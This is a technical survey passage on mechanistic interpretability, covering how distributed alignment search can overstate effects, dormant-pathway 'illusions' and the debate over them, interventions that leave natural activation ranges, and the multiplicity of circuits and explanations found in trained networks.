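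Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, training one direction at a time. At the final state, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction clearly beat it. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but trained with a squared error aimed at the total effect, the result was typically 3% away from it.

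The angle between the change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a largest effect of about 3.3 times the total. Predictions from the angle, which one can measure before any training, were typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect that a search found.

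Whole-state patching could understate a variable's effect if it also transfers other features that push the output the other way. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the two sentences use different subject nouns, one singular and one plural. But the change of noun doesn't explain why the effect of DAS exceeds the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the grammatical number changed, the median effect of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times for the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

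DAS doesn't always exceed the total effect. In sentences like those about John and Mary but with 20 different names, even the best single direction fell short of the total effect in every model, because different pairs of names need different directions. With subspaces of 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded the total effect on these sentences too.

### Effects inside the network

Patching one position in an earlier layer usually produces only part of the total effect, because the other positions still carry information about the base. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of whole-state patching separately at each place. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

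In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given a film review that contains the verb "cherished" or "hated". Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the trained direction produced 86%. Holding the later attention patterns at their base values reduced the direction's effect to 9%. Most of its effect had come from making later positions attend more to the verb, which patching the whole activation did not do.

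At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. But a map based only on DAS effects would show the network using the variable at all these places.

Using a squared error with the total effect as its target doesn't solve the problem here, because the network's own effect at most places is smaller than the total effect. The median excess was still 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the target to the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

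A direction can produce the excess without training. On tasks without names, the difference between average activations had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect. Cross-entropy matters because it leads training towards such directions.

### Reading benchmark scores

In CausalGym's published results, DAS beat whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. Four other methods, which choose their directions without measuring the effect on the output, did so in 92 of 1,044. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the released code that mixes up the token positions of the base and the source in 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS was ahead in all 90 comparisons. After they corrected the code, DAS was still ahead on the other 19 at each of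 the five model sizes they reran.

CausalGym also reports a selectivity score, which takes Hewitt and Liang's control for probes and adapts it to swaps. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes. Its lead in the main ranking is therefore poor evidence that it locates variables more precisely.

When a direction's effect exceeds the total, its IIA may or may not be higher than that of whole-state patching. If whole-state patching gives the right answer on every pair, a direction with three times its effect gets the same score of 100%. If whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, a larger effect can correct them and raise the score. At the final state, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded the total. This may explain why rotations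 sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy in the experiments with names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching next to every learned effect. This takes only a few extra runs per pair and works for any method. The mathematical account is less general. It predicts effects well at the final state, but inside the network, where much of the excess runs through attention, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places.

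The comparison checks the size of an effect but not whether the direction is correct. In the worked network, a squared error measured from the total effect rules out the direction with an effect of 4.24. It doesn't distinguish h1 from the equal mix, because both have an effect of exactly 2, and it also fails to rule out some directions that work through the dormant pathway.

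## Effects that an intervention creates

A swap can match the total effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The network in the worked example has hidden state (a, a, b, 0) and output weights (2, 0, 1, 4). Because h2 has an output weight of 0 and h4 is 0 on every input, neither unit carries a to the output. Yet swapping along the direction that weights h2 and h4 equally has the same effect on the output as swapping h1.

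### A swap through the dormant pathway

The direction is d = (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. If a is the base's value and a′ the source's, the two activations differ by a′ − a in h2 and by nothing in h4. Along d the difference is (a′ − a)/√2, so the swap adds

(0, (a′ − a)/2, 0, (a′ − a)/2)

to the base activation. The change in h2 has no effect. The change in h4 has a weight of 4, so y changes by 2(a′ − a), which is the total effect of changing a. For the base (−1, +1) and the source (+1, +1), the hidden state becomes (−1, 0, +1, +1) and the output is 3, although h1 still holds the base's value of −1. The swap gives 2a′ + b for all 16 pairs of inputs, so its IIA is 100%.

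Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Swapping the value along a direction changes the output only if that value differs between the two inputs and later layers read it. A mixed direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. Here h2 supplies the difference and h4 the connection to the output, so swapping either unit alone does not change the output.

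Intervening along a direction at an angle θ between h2 and h4 changes h4 by (a′ − a) cos θ sin θ. This change is largest at 45 degrees, when the direction combines h2 and h4 equally.

Swapping the whole pair has no effect, because h2 takes the source's value and h4 stays at zero. Swapping along the other diagonal, (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, changes y by −2(a′ − a), which cancels the change from the first. One could therefore say that the pair contains two representations of a with opposite effects, and that swapping along only one of them leaves its effect uncancelled.

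### An MLP between two groups of heads

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the four heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the later heads that use it, but it contributes little to the task.

Makelov et al. (2023) used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8, using base and source prompts that differed only in which name came first. They then split each direction into a part that later computation reads and a part that it doesn't. This is straightforward for the MLP, because its output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768 and so sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. In the residual stream, the later heads together read every direction, so the paper counted as "read" only the 192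 dimensions that feed the queries of the three main heads that write the name.

The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the repeated name has the higher logit on average. The brackets show the share of answers that changed to the repeated name.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
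|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Read part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Unread part only | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping only one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that later layers don't read. The read and unread parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75 (not necessarily in that order), close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. In the residual stream, removing the unread part had much less effect.

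Larger subspaces showed the same contrast between the MLP and the residual stream. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its directions into read and unread parts and swapped both, as if we swapped h2 and h4 separately instead of their mix. This removed only 17%. In the residual stream, the same split changed the figure from 190% to 200%.

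In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, trained a direction in this random MLP, and added the change it caused to the real MLP's output. The effect was larger than before, so such a direction can exist regardless of what the layer has learned. They expect to find one in most unused MLPs between two communicating components, because the MLP's output matrix can write in any direction of the stream and enough information about the variable usually survives the nonlinear function to supply the unread part.

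### Changing a fact without finding it

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP at the last token of the subject, so that swapping activations along it would replace one answer with the other. This often worked, but swapping only along the read part of the direction, or swapping the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the unread part of the direction and about 0.4 with the read part.

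This may explain Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact can work in layers that don't seem to store it. They used ROME, the editing method that Meng's team introduced alongside causal tracing. It changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, with vectors a and b chosen to produce a new answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely approximates a ROME edit. Without the unread part of that direction, the intervention hardly raised the probability of the new answer. An edit can therefore create a route for the new answer in a layer that never held the old one, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

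### The case against calling it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that natural activations can also vary along directions that later layers do not read. In the worked network, changing *a* moves the state along (1, 1, 0, 0), which includes the unread h2. A representation spread over many units will usually have some unread part, so a test that rejects representations for having one will reject good representations.

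Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the toy network from the original paper, which has hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The third unit carries x to the output, and Makelov and colleagues treat it as the correct answer. Wu and colleagues split that unit's direction into a part along the output weights and a part at right angles to them. Swapping only the part along the output weights keeps just 20% of the effect. The same calculation on the worked network is a bigger problem for the test, because h1 keeps 19% of its effect and the mix of h2 and h4 keeps 38%.

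These percentages depend on leaving the read part at its shortened length, but Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. In a network with a single output, the rescaled read part is always the direction of the output weights, so h1 and the mix both keep 100%. Neither version of the test can distinguish h1 from the mix unless we first divide the hidden state into components. If h2 and h4 form an MLP and h1 belongs to a stream that bypasses it, the read part of the mix is h4 alone, and swapping h4 has no effect.

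Wu and colleagues also object that linear algebra has no preferred axes. We can rotate h1, h2 and h4 in the worked network so that the mix becomes a unit of its own:

| Unit after the rotation | Value on normal inputs | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of h2 and h4 | 0.71a | 2.83 |
| Second unit | 1.22a | 0 |
| Third unit | 0 | 3.46 |
| h3 | b | 1 |

The output is still 2a + b, but the mix now carries a to the output, and h1 has become a mix of an unread unit and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their toy network has this property. They answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to combine an MLP's units with the residual stream, and that research on circuits has found that different components perform different functions.

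Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are partly convincing. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the sentences right, while intervening on the MLP direction changes only 4.2% of the answers. Wu and colleagues would take such a low figure to mean that DAS had found nothing, so a researcher who looked at IIA would not have been misled. They add that a large drop in logit difference need not change behaviour. If there are two possible names and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads pass on the position, so a component can matter even if intervening on it alone doesn't change the answer.

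The factual-recall experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the only algorithm a direction had to match was "return the source's answer". Many directions could do that, and there is no reason to expect them to work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of interventions. In their view, if a swap reliably controls the output in the way an algorithm predicts, it shows something real about the network's causal structure, even if that structure is inactive on normal inputs. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how the model reached its ordinary answers, because the trained direction in the random MLP would also meet it if its effect were large enough.

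Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and both sides accept the algebra. They disagree about whether the boundaries between components should decide which description is right, and about how strong the evidence from real models is. The results for the whole MLP and the random MLP make it unlikely that the layer 8 MLP normally passes on the position of the name. But the reply is right that a large unread part doesn't by itself discredit a direction.

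### States that no input produces

The swap along h2 and h4 puts the network in a state that no input produces. Rejecting every such swap would be too strict, because swapping h1 alone also produces an impossible state. That swap gives (+1, −1, +1, 0), but h1 and h2 are equal on every input.

Grant, Han and colleagues examine the problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (ICLR 2026). Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that contain every such combination of their points are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

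They also measured how far interventions move activations from natural ones in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping activations using a version of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

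A departure δ is harmless to a claim about the output if the later layers give the same result with and without it, that is, if f(h + δ) = f(h). Swapping h1 produces a state that differs from the natural state (+1, +1, +1, 0) only in h2, which doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in contexts the experiment didn't test.

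The harm a departure does depends on the claim. After the swap along h2 and h4, the state differs from the same natural state by (−2, −1, 0, +1). This changes y by −4 + 4 = 0, so the departure is harmless to a claim about y alone but harmful to the claim that a normally reaches the output through h2 and h4.

In one of their examples, an intervention that uses only simple averages can activate a hidden pathway. Three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages to the states from class B.

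| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both additions change the decision to A, but in the first case the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active for a natural member of either class. Grant and colleagues note that moving the altered state back into the range between the two natural A states removes the effect. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the state is moved to the midpoint between the A states. That midpoint is no more natural than the altered state, and it scores zero even though both A states score above zero.

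They then extend the example with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. Normally, the network never answers C when this number is below 1. After the addition in the first case, it answers C whenever the number is above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, and miss the change.

Swapping a single unit can be similarly misleading, even without any training. Suppose the output weights are (1, −1, ½, ½) and the first two units are always equal, so their contributions cancel. The base activations (1, 1, 1, 1) give an output of 1, and the source activations (3, 3, −1, −1) give −1. Replacing only the base's second value with the source's gives 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1, which matches the source's output even though the original difference between the outputs came from the last two units. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation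 is unlikely in practice.

### Training swaps to stay closer to natural states

Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss for DAS. For each swap, the researcher collects natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and averages them to get a target t. If ĥ is the state after the swap, the extra term is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t).

The researcher multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss. The next table shows the idea applied to three directions in the worked network, each with an IIA of 100%. The base is (−1, +1) and the source is (+1, +1), so the target is (+1, +1, +1, 0).

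| Direction swapped | State after the swap | Distance to nearest natural state | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (+1, −1, +1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Equal mix of h1 and h2 | (+1, +1, +1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix of h2 and h4 | (−1, 0, +1, +1) | 1.41 | 2.45 |

The extra term favours the mix of h1 and h2, which is how the state moves when a changes, even though the network does not read h2. Distance to the target also ranks h1 ahead of the route through h4, but distance to the nearest natural state ranks the h4 route first. A researcher who checked only whether a state looked natural would therefore wrongly prefer the h4 route.

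In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the extra term reduced the departures without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues then trained a small classifier on synthetic data with ten classes and tried a version of the term that covers only the dimensions carrying the variables. Used alone, this version reduced the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. It also helped when they trained the subspaces on closely spaced classes and tested them on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, differences in earth mover's distance accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes.

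The better results on new classes were obtained only on synthetic data. The term also penalises both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may exist even when the departure is smaller.

### Checks for a published result

A reader can start by comparing the learned swap with a patch, as for the inflated effects of DAS, but patching only the smallest component that contains the direction instead of the whole hidden state. In the worked network, patching the whole hidden state changes y by 2(a′ − a), the same as swapping the mix of h2 and h4, so comparing those two doesn't help. Patching only h2 and h4 changes y by zero. If swapping a trained direction has a large effect and patching its component has none, either the component contains effects that cancel or the swap has created a new effect.

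This check is harder to apply in the residual stream, which has no smaller component to patch. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there anyway, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position must go through the stream. Searching there reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the hidden layer in the worked example is also a complete bottleneck and still contains the misleading mix.

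The next check swaps the part of the direction that later layers can read separately from the part they can't. If swapping the readable part alone has no effect, and that part hardly varies on normal inputs, it is dormant. This check is most informative for an MLP or an attention head, where the output matrix determines what later layers can read.

A paper should also report how far its swaps move the state from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance,

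D = √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)),

where μ is the average natural activation and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. It flags activations with D above 2 by default, and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the output. Both rules need care. For activations with a bell-shaped distribution in 768 dimensions, natural states typically have a D of about 28, so the threshold should come from natural activations that the researcher held back. And a correct swap can have a large effect too. In the worked network, the swap of h1 leaves the natural states and produces the whole total effect, so this rule would call it pernicious.

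Developing better detectors requires cases in which the answer is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates some by adding pathways to real models. On the benchmark's prompts, these pathways have no effect unless an intervention activates them, and the paper scores detectors on whether they identify the interventions that do.

Finally, the swap should work on other inputs and in both directions. Suppose the network in the worked example applies a ReLU to h4 before it reaches the output. Normal outputs stay the same because h4 is normally zero. Swapping along h2 and h4 to raise a from −1 to +1 sets h4 to 1 and still gives y = 3 when b is +1. The reverse swap sets h4 to −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so y stays at 3 instead of falling to −1. Swapping h1 gives the right answer in both directions.

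## When several explanations pass the same tests

In the worked network, with hidden state (a, a, b, 0) and output weights (2, 0, 1, 4), swaps between normal inputs give the same output along h1 as along the equal mix of h1 and h2. No other direction in their plane passes the test, because swapping along a unit direction (c, s) changes y by c(c + s) times the total effect of changing a. That is the right amount only if s = 0, which is h1, or s = c, which is the equal mix.

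We built that network by hand. To find out how often the same thing happens in trained networks, researchers can start with networks small enough that they can check every candidate explanation.

### Searching a tiny network completely

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trains small networks on logic gates. Its main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

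The team searched this network using the two usual interpretability methods. One is to start with a location by finding a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that still gives the right outputs after everything else is deleted, and then work out what each of its units computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and use swaps and IIA to look for units that match its variables.

When the team started with locations, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to give each unit a logic gate that agreed with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete sets of gates per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. When they started with algorithms, they tested only two candidates and found 159 ways to match them to units with an IIA of 100%, including some for each candidate.

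A second XOR network shows where such numbers come from. One of its units reads two earlier units, which can be described as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). The later unit could be computing the OR of these two or copying the NAND unit. The two descriptions differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens. One can also choose where to put the boundary between "0" and "1" for the later unit. A boundary at 0.777 separates the input with two 1s from all the others, while a boundary at 0.987 separates the inputs with exactly one 1 from the rest, in which case the unit already computes XOR. A few such options for each unit multiply into thousands of explanations.

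Some of these explanations differ only in which activations we call 0 and which we call 1. For inputs p and q, two of the formulas that matched this network were "(p or q) and not (p and q)" and "not ((p and q) or not (p or q))". These are logically equivalent and can use the same two units. Other matches put "p or q" in a different unit, and relabeling the activations can't account for that difference.

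The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search by location and from 8 to 3,700 for the search by algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and units, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. To save time, the team skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network, so the true numbers for the search by location are higher. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, although the decrease was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. The team had expected a decrease because a network that computes more gates should have less spare capacity.

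It's unclear what this implies for large models. A logic gate has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts that explanations could use. The team tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

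### Different circuits for one copying task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat an automatic search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the sixth. The task has five versions, four with words from different frequency bands and one with a mixture. The search goes through the connections between components, replaces the value each one carries with a value from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the prediction hardly changes. Three runs per version on each model gave 75 circuits.

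The circuits looked somewhat specialised. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, while two circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and it appeared in all five models.

To test whether the differences between the versions mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five versions shared and added those found for only one band. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The shared connections alone reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But adding the connections found in at least three of the five versions made up at least 99% of the shortfall in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization".

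The positive control used small transformers trained on a task where a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

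The copying circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits for common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. That is plausible, since the pattern did not recur in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

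They also swapped the whole residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the layers they report for this test are close to the end of the network. By then, the stream may already hold the answer in a form shared across bands, however the model arrived at it.

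### Different settings and contradictory statements

Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly varied the words and kept the method the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) instead varied seven choices an analyst has to make about the method, such as how to ablate a connection, which score to measure and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the familiar sentences about John and Mary, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common.

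Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing which layers matter most and how widely the computation spreads. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Small circuits mostly pointed to late layers and large ones to early layers. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone still differed for 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the searches found some real structure but not enough to determine a single answer.

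The two most common statements may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled for these sentences runs through many layers, so a small circuit that covered its later layers and a large one that included more of its earlier layers could both partly describe the same computation.

### Whether the circuits do the same thing

Mahale rejects the idea that the circuits are interchangeable, and answers Bayat Makou and colleagues directly. Two of Mahale's circuits agreed on whether they got an example right in 60.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa compares this agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that one would expect if the circuits' errors were unrelated:

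κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and here it was 0.015. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed in 78% to 93% of cases in the four larger models, which appears to directly contradict this score.

But their figure needs the same correction. Their circuits for these models were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the model. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of cases. At 96%, they agree in about 92%. So the agreement in the copying experiment is also close to what unrelated errors would produce. On this point, the two studies differ less in their data than in their conclusions.

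The studies define "doing the same thing" differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues test whether a circuit keeps its overall accuracy on other words, while Mahale tests whether two circuits fail on the same examples. Two circuits could share a mechanism but make different mistakes because each is missing a few connections that the other has. They would pass the accuracy test but fail Mahale's.

The circuits accepted in the studies also differ in accuracy. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right on only about half of the examples. Circuits this small and inaccurate are unlikely to behave alike. The low kappa is good evidence that Mahale's circuits aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has several mechanisms, because each circuit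 is a damaged copy of the model and can fail in its own way.

### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Cammarata's essay in favour of neurons describes a riddle about *The Lion King* for which removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

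Three models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched the 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Between one and eight of the original 12 neurons were enough in each of the 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

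This apparent redundancy seems to depend on how confident the model was. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the first-step answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers need to be tested on new cases.

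A network that adds up copies of a value can be expected to show this pattern. Take the version of the worked network with output weights (1, 1, 1, 4), and suppose that its answer is the sign of y. The source has a = +1. On the base (−1, +1), y is −1, and patching either h1 or h2 raises it to +1, so each unit can change the answer alone. On the base (−1, −1), y is −3. Patching either unit raises it only to −1, so both must be patched to change the answer. The network adds up the same two copies in both cases, but y has to move further in the second. In Yavuz's groups, too, the neurons' combined effect was fairly close to the sum of their separate effects.

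Part of the effect also came from disruption alone. Patching the same neurons with values from a two-step question unrelated to Simba typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, the conclusion depended on the type of ablation. Twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B seemed important for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27% and had nearly as large an effect on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had no such effect. Yet replacing the twelve neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The values are nearly the same for every such question, so zeroing them mainly removes a constant. A researcher who used only zero ablation and a random control might have concluded that the neurons held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

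### Redundancy, wording and method

These results have at least three different causes, and each needs its own remedy.

A network may really contain several routes that can each do the task. Showing this requires removing the routes separately and then together, as Gong and colleagues did with GPT-2's backup heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish redundancy. It is equally consistent with redundant routes and with a search that can stop at any of several minimal circuits. Their ablations also limit the possible redundancy. When they removed a circuit and left all the other connections in place, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less, so the remaining connections could not do the task alone.

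Two explanations may also describe one mechanism in different words, like the two formulas for XOR that use the same units, or descriptions of the same network before and after a rotation of its weights. If each description can be translated into the other and both predict the same result for every intervention, the difference is harmless, and counting them as rivals overstates the problem.

The remaining variation comes from the method. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three runs on the same frequency band, although the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. A researcher can reduce this noise by repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, but repetition doesn't remove differences caused by deliberate choices of method. In Mahale's study, fixing the score used to judge circuits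 lowered the share of differing statements from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference.

A lenient test of finished circuits can also make quite different circuits all look complete. Many studies let a selected component keep all its outgoing connections, including those the search excluded. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their shared connections this way, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

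### Comparison with untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues, who include members of the Grenoble team, turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and records its score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then run it on B networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

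With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but Méloux and colleagues could not distinguish the probes' accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, they could distinguish the two only at the middle layers. The other layers may still hold part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings, as it was in ELMo.

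Comparing a trained network with a randomised one tests only the parts that were randomised. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the trained blocks contribute something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

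The circuit studies randomised the explanation and kept the network unchanged. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits each beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Both kinds of control rule out explanations that do no better than chance, but neither distinguishes between two explanations that pass. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues call the correction a low bar.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

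When several explanations pass the same tests, it may not matter which one is right. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the view that an explanation of a network is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. Wu and colleagues took a similar position when they defended DAS.

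Explanations that match on every tested input can differ on the next one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that passing a test supports a broader conclusion only if an explanation that would fail later could not have passed it. This seems right for claims about safety, which usually concern situations that nobody has tested. The objection is weaker against an engineer who uses an explanation only on the kind of input where it has already worked.

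Those who want a single explanation can look for stricter criteria, but simplicity alone isn't enough. In the version of the worked network with a backup, the output includes the extra term 2h2(1 − h1²). If we keep only h1 and h3, or only h2 and h3, and set the other units to zero, the output is still 2a + b. Both explanations match the network's output exactly on normal inputs, and they are equally simple, with two units each.

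Interventions can distinguish between explanations that pass the same tests. Patching h2 in the full network changes nothing, but the explanation with h2 and h3 predicts a change. Setting h1 to zero also changes nothing, because h2 takes over as a backup, but the explanation with h1 and h3 predicts that a will disappear from the output. Only an explanation with all three units predicts both results correctly. Someone who cares only about swaps between normal inputs could still leave h2 out, so the best explanation depends on which interventions it needs to cover.

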